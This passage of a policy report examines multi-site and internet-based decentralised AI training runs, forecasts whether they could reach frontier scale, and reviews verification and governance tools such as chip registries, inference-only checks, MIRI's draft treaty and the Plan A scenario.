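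Although the design is feasible, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Extra links can fail, separate sites need separate permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the network could carry. The article's subtitle predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt data centres before they spread their training runs, but the text is less definite. There, Epoch AI expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and linked clusters once developers want more than ten gigawatts.

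Single sites have kept growing since then, and Colossus 2, the largest in August 2026, draws close to a gigawatt on the figures given earlier. But Microsoft linked Atlanta and Wisconsin before anyone had a multi-gigawatt campus, so neither version exactly fits what companies have built. Developers seem to be enlarging sites and linking them at the same time, probably because a link costs so little compared with the sites it connects.

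### One run in many buildings

Multi-site training makes it less safe for inspectors to assume that each run happens in one building. The capacity of a company's largest site used to show roughly how large a model the company could train. Now an inspector has to add up the capacity of all the sites the company could connect, including rented ones. Regulators who assess each building separately for registration would underestimate the computing power used in a multi-site run.

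The sites would still be easy to find. In Epoch AI's design, the smallest has about 300 megawatts and the largest almost 800, and public trackers of data centres generally include any site that will reach about 100. Even the smallest would perform about 3% of the run, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 15 times California's threshold. Companies that split a run to get more electricity want every site to be as large as the local grid allows. The fibre would be visible too, because crews would have to lay about 120 pairs of strands along thousands of kilometres of highway.

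A developer who wanted to hide the sites would make them small instead. Epoch AI notes in passing that very small data centres offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them". The earlier example of a hundred-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP shows how large a penalty concealment would bring if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

| Number of sites | Compute needed | H100s in total | H100s per site | Power per site |
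|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 29,000 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 8 | 1.5× | 44,000 | 5,400 | 7.6 MW |
| 100 | 2.5× | 71,000 | 710 | 1 MW |
| 10,000 | 6× | 174,000 | 17 | 0.02 MW |

The last two rows depend on the untested extrapolation. In the last row, 17 chips might not have enough memory for a copy of a frontier model. The developer would also have to buy six times as many chips, which would cost over $5 billion instead of $900 million at 2025 server prices. An order that large is hard to hide from chip sellers.

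Splitting a run across eight sites is a more realistic danger, because researchers have tested that number, though only with small models. The developer would need at most 50% more chips. It could then replace one 40-megawatt site, which outsiders have some chance of noticing, with eight sites of under 8 megawatts each, which they would probably miss.

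## Whether volunteer and internet networks can reach frontier scale

A developer who splits a run among eight small sites still has to buy tens of thousands of chips. A network of independent participants avoids that purchase because they contribute hardware they already have. Several such networks have trained language models over the internet since 2024, but the largest published run took about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4.

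### The main runs

In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals on three continents contributed servers with eight H100s each. The run took 42 days, with at most 14 servers working at once. When the servers were spread across all three continents, the chips spent 83% of their time computing and the rest exchanging data. When four of 12 servers dropped out together, the team chose to restart from a saved copy.

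INTELLECT-1 was roughly as good as small models from 2023. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, compared with 35.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B. All three were trained on a trillion tokens. The leading models of 2024 were far larger. Dong and colleagues report that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens with 16,000 H100s, which works out at 600 times INTELLECT-1's compute. Prime Intellect's partners used outputs from that Llama model to improve INTELLECT-1 after pre-training. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B is a fairer comparison, because it took about as much compute as INTELLECT-1 at around the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the two are similarly capable, so training over the internet doesn't seem to have wasted much of the computation.

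*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used a network only for reinforcement learning, starting from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba. Contributors generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, some on consumer graphics cards, while a trusted central cluster updated the parameters. Sending each new 62-gigabyte version of the model to contributors took about 14 minutes. Contributors could cheat by running a smaller model, so they had to submit a compact record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A validator could check this record up to 100 times faster than the contributor had produced the answer. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines, which together used four times as much compute as the central cluster.

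Jaghouar and colleagues say that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B. However, Kryś and colleagues cite a later comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse, and they can't tell whether decentralised training is the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

The two largest pre-training runs over the internet are Consilience 40B, from the start-up Nous Research, and Covenant-72B, from Covenant AI. Consilience accepted only approved participants. Covenant AI let anyone with the right hardware join and rewarded them through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). At least 70 participants contributed, an average of 17 per round. They trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging results over links with upload speeds of 110 megabits a second.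 A validator tested whether each update reduced the model's error on small samples of text. Anyone whose update helped more with random text than with the text assigned to them got a negative score, because they might have copied someone else's work.

Lidin and colleagues tested these models and three centrally trained ones under the same conditions. INTELLECT-1 scores lower here than in its own report because the prompts included no worked examples. The compute figures are calculated from parameter and token counts.

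| Model | Trained | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Over the internet | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Centrally | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
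| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Centrally | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centrally | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Consilience scored no better than random guessing on MMLU, a test with four options per question. Kryś and colleagues note that the early runs were mostly meant to show that decentralised training was feasible, not to maximise performance.

Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with 57% of the compute. But LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B learned from a better collection of text published later, so the result doesn't show that training over the internet loses no efficiency. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. They compared their method with ordinary training on the same data only in small experiments.

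Covenant-72B is far behind other models of its time. Its chat version scored 26% on the MATH test, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had scored 84% a year earlier. The test conditions differed, and much of the gap probably comes from reasoning training, which Covenant AI left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released a month after the Covenant-72B paper, took about 20 times as much compute to train.

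### Where the record stands

Covenant-72B appears to hold the record for compute, but 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for size. The company says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. A model of that size would have to train on more than 740 billion tokens to exceed Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs began retraining the model in March 2026 and promised to publish its weights and benchmark results, which would make the claim easier to check.

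A smaller run in 2026 came closer to volunteers sharing their home computers. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in favour of decentralised training, reports that the start-up Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June on thousands of different graphics cards, including gaming cards. In late July, the article still described the 72-billion-parameter run as the record.

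By contrast, each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips that are each more than twice as fast as an H100. Every participant would therefore have exceeded the 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that decentralised training runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years if the compute used for each kept growing at the same rate. Compute for decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was then training Covenant-72B. Epoch AI put Templar's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre such as Microsoft's site near Atlanta, at 3 × 10²⁰.

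The gap shrinks by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year, so closing it in five and a half years implies a starting gap of 4^5.5, or about 2,050. This is larger than both gaps Epoch AI gives, which are 300-fold between the facilities and 1,000-fold between the largest runs. Epoch AI does not explain the difference, but it may have used a trend line fitted to past runs.

| Starting gap | Basis | Years to close | Date |
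|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Templar and a frontier data centre | 4.1 | Early 2030 |
| 1,000 | Largest decentralised runs and Grok 4 | 5.0 | End of 2030 |
| 2,050 | Implied by Epoch AI's five and a half years | 5.5 | Mid-2031 |
| 3,800 | Templar's speed recalculated from Lidin and colleagues | 5.9 | Late 2031 |

The last row uses the details of the Covenant-72B run. In each round, up to 20 participants each took 30 training steps, with 192 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, for a total of up to 236 million tokens. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 10²⁰ FLOP. A round lasted just over 21 minutes, so the network's speed was about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. The reason for the difference is unclear, but using the lower speed adds less than two years to the forecast.

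The growth rate matters more. A 600,000-fold increase over exactly five years is 14-fold a year rather than 20-fold, and at that rate a 2,050-fold gap would take over seven years to close because the frontier is growing too. Recent growth looks slower still. Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024. That is growth of 4.7-fold a year, no faster than at the frontier. If growth continued at this rate, decentralised training would never catch up, but two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large new run could change the estimate.

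### How large a network could become

Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods to reduce communication, and Epoch estimates that sending fewer and smaller numbers would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. Since the best amount of training text grows with model size, that run would take 64 times as much compute. Exchanging data while the chips keep working could double the model size again and quadruple the compute. With all these improvements, a run could reach about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold, but nobody has tested them together at that scale.

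In February 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the internet was too slow and unreliable to train a frontier model on ordinary computers. Covenant-72B has since weakened the argument about speed, at least for participants with powerful servers. Its chips spent about 94% of their time computing, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

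Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI compares decentralised training with the largest volunteer project, the largest cryptocurrency network and the world's stock of AI chips.

Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins fold, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. Sustained for a hundred days, that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training runs of GPT-4's generation and twice the European threshold, but the peak was temporary. Kryś and colleagues count some 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors at the peak, and warn that speed in protein simulation does not translate directly into speed in AI training. If spreading the training across many sites cut its efficiency sixfold, as Epoch AI estimates for 10,000 sites, the hundred-day run would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used for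 R1.

Bitcoin is a much larger precedent. Its miners run specialised machines that compete for new coins by making guesses. The network makes about 943 quintillion guesses a second. A mining company estimates that the equipment and buildings for each quintillion guesses a second cost $30 million, which puts the whole network at about $28 billion. Mining machines cannot train AI models, but Epoch AI calculates that the same money would build an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's. With the same sixfold loss, the run would be roughly equivalent to Grok 4's.

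In principle, idle AI chips could supply enough compute without new purchases. A hundred-day training run the size of Grok 4's would need less than 1% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. But five companies own most of that stock, and they have little reason to lend chips to a rival project. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, even if each company combines several sites.

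From the first two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for runs 50 to 5,000 times as large if they also lasted longer. It says the current growth could therefore continue for three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, runs would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch AI may have mistakenly used fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap with frontier runs closes, which would give three to six years. If so, it has more reason than it claims to doubt that these networks will reach frontier scale.

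The largest training runs are also growing, and if they keep growing fivefold a year, they will pass 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP just over a year after Grok 4. Even a network with as much money as Bitcoin would then be behind the leaders, and training over slow links would make its model somewhat worse. Epoch AI therefore doubts that decentralised training will reach the frontier this decade. It expects the leading companies to avoid internet training because they can afford more efficient data centres.

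Networks could still reproduce older capabilities. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6- to 16-fold a year, then after about two and a half to four years a training run the size of Covenant-72B's could reproduce a capability that first appeared in a run the size of Grok 4's, even if networks did not grow. Epoch AI expects them to grow, and thinks they will not trail far behind the frontier.

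### The builders' case

The companies building these networks are more confident about how large they can grow. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), written for Pluralis, Alexander Long accepts that unpaid volunteers will not provide enough computing power, but argues that paid participants could. He points to Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's planned purchases of H100s for 2024 would draw. A network could start by making small, specialised models that people already want, and attract more participants as it grew. Jaghouar and colleagues make a similar argument from Bitcoin in the INTELLECT-1 report.

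Long also expects some costs to be lower. Home computers don't need industrial cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's running costs, and small groups of machines can use cheap power that a large site could not. He concedes that small devices may do less work per watt, but he thinks size matters more than cost, because the largest network would train the best model and most users would choose that model.

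The comparison with Bitcoin has become less impressive since 2024. At 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 17 gigawatts, as much as Bitcoin mining did in 2022. A training network also needs money to pay its participants. Bitcoin pays miners in new coins, and Covenant AI similarly paid participants in Bittensor's currency. But Covenant AI gave its model away, so it could not rely on selling access to cover the cost. Such rewards depend on investors continuing to value the currency.

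Other builders want to let smaller machines participate. When a model's layers are split across machines, ordinary training needs constant communication, because the correction for an early layer depends on all the later ones. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by giving each group of layers, or block, its own task. Each block learns to recover the correct continuation of a text from the preceding text and a copy of the continuation with random noise added. Some blocks train with heavy noise and others with light noise. To write text, the system starts with pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order. Each participant therefore needs only enough memory for one block.

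Toth and Oprisa's BlockTrain offers a way around the memory limit of home computers, but it has been tested only in training runs many orders of magnitude below frontier scale. In the best test, a 12-layer model reached an error of 1.36 in predicting text, close to the 1.32 of a model trained in the usual way. That test ran on a single graphics chip, and a run on three machines connected over the public internet had a higher error of 1.81. In simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the participants' updates arrived in time. Toth and Oprisa also mention a model shape with 75.8 billion parameters, but that comes from a test of running a model, not training one.

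All these builders have a commercial interest in the technology they recommend, since Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Spheroid Labs, where Toth and Oprisa work, are companies developing it. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million between them. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute and infrastructure every 32 hours in late 2026. These companies would need far more investment to assemble a frontier-scale network.

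Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but among the possible benefits they describe is that more people could help develop advanced models and own a share in them. This might reduce the economic and political power of a few large companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls decentralised training a "political technology" for this reason, according to *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, an article on the German cryptocurrency site BTC-ECHO. So far, the gain in access has been modest, because a participant in the largest run needed a server that few people could afford.

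Access to private data may be a more distinctive advantage. Hospitals, carmakers and individuals hold data they don't want to give to an AI company. They could train a shared model on their own machines and send only the changes in its parameters. Countries could cooperate in the same way without moving data across borders. None of the large pre-training runs has demonstrated this benefit, because they all used public text.

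### Who could stop a run

Kryś and colleagues worry that nobody could stop a fully decentralised training run or be held responsible for its results. Participants would find one another, divide the work and check the results without a central server or organisation. If the authorities disconnected some machines, the rest could reorganise and accept replacements. Running a finished model might become just as hard to stop. Running an open-weight model for many users usually takes a large cluster, whose owner can shut it down, but a network of small machines would have no such owner. People in the field recognise this "no off-switch" problem, but Kryś and colleagues know of no clear solution.

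No training network had reached that point when they wrote in 2025, and the main runs still depended on identifiable organisations. INTELLECT-2 used Prime Intellect's trusted cluster and a central program that assigned the work. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a validator chose which updates to use. A court could order any of these organisations to stop providing its service. But builders want to remove such dependencies, and Prime Intellect plans to replace its central coordination with direct links between participants.

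A blockchain may also be less decentralised than it appears. Covenant AI has since left Bittensor, and Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralisation theatre", saying that a co-founder of Bittensor had far more control than the public believed. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant AI also complained that Bittensor had suspended payments to Covenant's projects, but nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. If they are true, one person could do a lot to disrupt a supposedly open network, and a government would know whom to approach.

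Stopping the organisers might not end the training. Every Covenant-72B participant held a full copy of the model, and Covenant AI also published copies from intermediate stages. If a regulator had shut down the run halfway through, another group could have continued training from the last copy on its own chips.

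## What verification could still check as computation spreads

A group that takes over an interrupted training run needs a copy of the model and enough chips to continue. Inspectors can hardly track copies of a file, but they can track chips, because a few factories make them and somebody has to buy, house and power them. So most ideas for keeping verification useful as AI computation spreads rely less on large buildings and more on the chips, the work they do and the people who operate them.

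### What each instrument needs

| Instrument | What has to stay concentrated | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Chips in large buildings | Runs spread over smaller sites, more efficient chips and algorithms |
| Site registration | Frontier training at a limited number of sites | Falling compute requirements, which push the registration line down |
| Chip registry and location checks | Chip manufacturing | Chips sold before the registry began, new manufacturers, training on consumer hardware |
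| Checks on what chips run | Chips in known places that inspectors can reach | Training that resembles inference, low-communication training |
| Inspections | A manageable number of sites | Many small sites above the registration line |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Work that needs many skilled people | Small teams, automated research |

Of the verification methods, satellite imagery relies most on data centers being large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes it as a useful independent check on permits and company announcements, and suggests using it alongside other methods. Satellite images will reveal less over time, even if nobody hides anything, because chips are becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites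 an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, a training run that needs a 40-megawatt site today would need about 10 megawatts in three years with the same algorithms.

Registration works for a site of any size if the operator is honest. But an operator who plans to break the rules won't register, so inspectors need another way to find undeclared sites.

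With existing technology, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of access can often make up for missing technical tools. However, someone standing next to a server can learn almost nothing about its computations without special equipment, so visits are more useful for confirming where the chips are than what they do.

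Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The others are security features inside chips, devices that record the data chips exchange, and sensors that measure things like power use. They want each layer to provide evidence on its own, so that the scheme still works if one fails.

The layers of verification that depend on people work best against large projects. Suppose everyone who knows about a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report is 98%, but with 20 it is 33%. A run spread over many sites may involve more technicians and purchases, which would help inspectors. Automated research would have the opposite effect, because fewer people would need to know. A government could also threaten its staff, so the real chances of a report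 may be much lower.

### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue in a MIRI report that inspectors checking an international agreement should track AI chips rather than data centres. One of their reasons is that small sites are hard to find. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and they think a government could probably hide one. If developers can link such sites into a single training run, watching only the largest buildings is not enough.

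Data centres are also a poor match for what the agreement would regulate. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data centres' power is used for work other than AI. If every site above 5 megawatts had to register, inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of buildings, most of them without AI chips. Some would house classified government networks, and those governments would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

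Scher and Thiergart's last reason is that fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter for AI, so inspectors could count new chips before they spread. The two would still monitor data-centre construction, and they accept that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic rules, where the regulator faces companies rather than a hostile state.

A chip registry would start with a count of existing chips, based on owners' reports and inspections. Factories would then report every new chip, and owners would report sales and moves. Cameras could confirm that registered chips stay in place, or several servers around the world could send signals to each chip and time its replies. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must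 be within 1,000 kilometres. Each chip signs its replies with a digital key, and the security of the check depends on keeping that key secret.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board treats controlling the movement of chips and changing their design as separate options. A registry can begin with ordinary chips and add location checks once suitable hardware exists.

Chips already sold are the main weakness of this approach. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total, so older chips would matter even though most of the world's AI chips may soon be new enough for a registry to have recorded them at the factory. Their draft treaty would therefore require governments to find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power data and short-notice inspections. They don't think voluntary declarations would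 be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Ageing reduces this problem only slowly. Old chips fail, and they use more electricity than new ones for the same work. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the remaining chips can train better models every year. At that rate, 200,000 unregistered chips could in two years train a model that would take 1.8 million of the same chips today.

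A registry would also miss chips from a new manufacturer outside the agreement. The definition of an AI chip may have to change, as it already has in American export controls. A registry that included consumer graphics cards would have to track hardware in people's homes. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large-scale attempt to combine consumer hardware.

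### How many places inspectors might have to check

If an agreement requires every site with at least a certain number of chips to register, dividing the world's stock of chips by that number gives the maximum number of sites that would have to register. The table uses Epoch AI's first and revised estimates of the stock at the end of 2025.

| Registration line (H100-equivalents) | Most sites possible with 15.7 million | Most sites possible with 20.2 million |
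|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 160 | about 200 |
| 5,000 | about 3,100 | about 4,000 |
| 16 | about 980,000 | about 1.3 million |

These are upper limits, and the real numbers are much lower because many sites are far above any of these thresholds. Colossus 2, a single site, has enough capacity for 69,000 units of 16 chips. The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute. If their chips stayed in large facilities, the remaining 4.6 million chips in the first estimate could form at most 285,000 units of 16.

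An international agency could realistically check 160 sites, but checking 285,000 would be closer to a tax authority's work, with routine declarations and random visits. Even if inspectors visited only 1% of registered sites during a training run that used 300 of them, they would have a 95% chance of visiting at least one of the 300. They would still have to recognise what the chips were doing, and random visits to registered sites would not find unregistered ones.

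The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If compute requirements fall threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a threshold of 100,000 chips would have to drop to 16 in about eight years. Scher and Thiergart think it more likely that monitoring will have to cover much more compute over time, though they can imagine a favourable future in which inspectors need to watch only the 50 largest data centres.

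### Checking that chips only run permitted models

An agreement that stopped new training would probably let people keep using existing models. Inference-only verification, which checks that chips are running models and not training them, would make this possible. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and be able to install equipment there, but the chips would not have to be in a few large buildings.

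One method is to limit how much data can enter and leave each rack of chips. Text takes up little space, but racks that train a model together normally exchange a correction for every parameter at each step. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a one-byte correction for each of a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours. If each step took ten seconds of computing, the limit would make training about 10,000 times slower.

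Low-communication training makes this limit less effective. With methods like those used for Covenant-72B, the limit might slow training only about tenfold, although nobody knows whether they work for a much larger model across thousands of racks. The limit would also interfere with legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

Inspectors could instead record what goes in and out of the chips and repeat a random sample of the calculations. If the permitted model gives the same output from the same input, the chips were running that model. Inspectors would collect the data with network taps, which copy traffic between machines. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap can record traffic at its own level of the network or on its way to higher levels, but can miss traffic that stays at lower levels. For example, a tap on the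 links between racks does not record what chips in the same rack send one another.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample of calculations. If they repeat one in a thousand, an operator who falsifies 3,000 has a 95% chance of being caught. The results must be exactly repeatable, which normal AI software does not guarantee. Software that makes them repeatable adds little overhead, 5% according to the AI company Thinking Machines.

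Secrecy is a harder problem, because if the inspectors' machine repeats the calculations, it has to hold the company's model and some of its customers' questions. Inspectors could limit how fast data leaves the machine. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years. But a description of a valuable training method might fit into 10 kilobytes, which would take 80 seconds to copy.

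If the company's machine repeats the calculations, the company keeps its secrets, but inspectors cannot read the program. Researchers have suggested that inspectors instead check that each output needs only a small input and little computation. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much text as answering a question based on a million tokens, so a strict limit might allow inference and rule out training. It is not yet known whether the limit would hold against new training methods.

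Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory avoid the choice between the two machines, because they let a company prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. In early tests with tiny models, proving that a model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing it. Inspectors would need proofs for only a small random sample of tokens, perhaps one in a billion, but each proof could take several orders of magnitude longer for answers based on long texts.

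Another idea is to erase the chips' memory regularly, so that changes to a model cannot build up, and then reload only permitted models. The engineering company Amodo Design tested a way to prove that a rack's memory was empty. The test took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unerased. A business would have little use for a rack that is offline for a day at each check, but a faster version may be possible if the rack has no long-term storage.

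None of these methods has to be perfect, because some chips will escape monitoring anyway. If a share u of the world's chips is unmonitored and the checks make training s times slower on the rest, the training capacity that remains is

u + (1 − u) / s.

If 0.1% of chips are unmonitored, a tenfold slowdown on the rest leaves about 10% of the original capacity, and a thousandfold slowdown leaves 0.2%. A larger slowdown would help little, because the total can't fall below 0.1%. If 1.4% of chips were unmonitored, even perfect checks would leave 1.4% of capacity, so finding the missing chips would be more useful than improving the checks.

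### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty accounts for the spread of computation by setting low limits at the start and trying to slow the progress that would undermine them. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs free of controls. It would also require clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities.

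These limits work well together for a single cluster. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with the largest legal unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit, but not the upper one in any useful time. The limits work less well when several sites train together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models this case and finds that the hardware needed to exceed a threshold from unregistered sites costs little at 10²⁴ FLOP but billions of dollars at 10²⁶. MIRI chose a low limit for safety, but that also makes it cheaper to break, so the draft depends heavily on tracking chips as well as sites.

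Scher and colleagues give further reasons for restricting research. They expect that, at the current rate of progress, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible. They also worry that another sudden advance might come with little warning. By one estimate, the switch to Transformers reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Approaches other than deep learning, the technology behind current models, might need far less compute from the start.

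To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Inspectors would also compare every approved training run with a list of permitted methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the ban.

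That group would have been easier to watch before AI agents started doing research. As agents take on more research tasks, a small team with enough chips may soon be able to do the work of a larger one. Checks on chips would then have to cover AI research done through inference, which a rule against training does not restrict.

The draft leaves existing chips in use so that people can continue to benefit from current AI, but this means a country that left the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, Scher and colleagues think such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much more time to respond. They prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspections and enforcement, but say this compromise may not strike the best balance.

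Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Scher and colleagues want to stop before that point because controlling who runs a model would be much more invasive than controlling who trains one.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, recommends a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the deal. Each country would first install devices in the other's data centres to check that they were running only inference. Verified training would follow once inspectors had tools to check it.

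This order makes sense because inference is easier to check. Inspectors can compare an output with a fixed, approved model, while training changes the model and may involve new code. During the early years, inspectors could still test finished models. But reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, so the checks have to establish where a model's answers go, and a company must not have many unmonitored chips that it could use to train on those answers.

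Plan A estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States enforced the plan competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate of a secret project's size is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery.

The 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be a small share of the total, but they could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days, ten times the computation used to train Grok 4. Both sides would have to believe that the monitored projects would stay far enough ahead to make a secret project unattractive. The estimates are very uncertain, and the team reports that its members' intuitions differed on this part of the plan.

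The plan keeps increasing the world's supply of chips but tries to hold back algorithmic progress. The reasoning is that new algorithms would spread to secret projects, whereas chips in monitored data centres would not. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, calls the additional chips "dry tinder" because, if the deal collapsed, their owners could quickly use them for the research it had prevented.

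A variant of the plan would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithmic research continue, though more slowly because there would be less compute for experiments. One contributor to the scenario thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. It may also be easier to enforce, since chips are easier to track than ideas. But the compute needed for dangerous capabilities would still fall.

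Some readers of the scenario think it underestimates how much algorithms could improve. One argues that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants governments to punish researchers who share advanced methods. Plan A restricts algorithmic progress, but it also requires companies to publish their research, so that nobody can conceal a dangerous advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replies that a ban on sharing ideas would probably worsen public debate about the risks, though he is open to one with enough political support.

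Another reader points out that monitoring could undermine any such ban. If American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about an extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Counting chips could no longer reassure either side, because the algorithm would need few of them.

### Limiting how companies divide their compute

Governments could also regulate what companies use their chips for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a milder rule that would let companies continue research with a smaller share of their chips.

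Under this proposal, each company keeps a record of all the computing it does, including who ran each job, on which chips, for how long, and with which model and data. It converts the hours to a common unit, then uses AI systems and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from the research it says does not improve capabilities. An outside auditor checks the result.

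In one example, a company uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities before the limit applies, including 2% that serves customers but also produces text for later training. Under the limit, the share used to improve capabilities falls to 20%, and 51% of the company's compute serves customers.

Such a rule is less vulnerable to several of the changes that weaken training thresholds. It covers reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pre-training, and a company gains nothing by dividing a run among its sites. But it works only for companies that inspectors know about and whose chips they can count, and a secret project would not publish a report.

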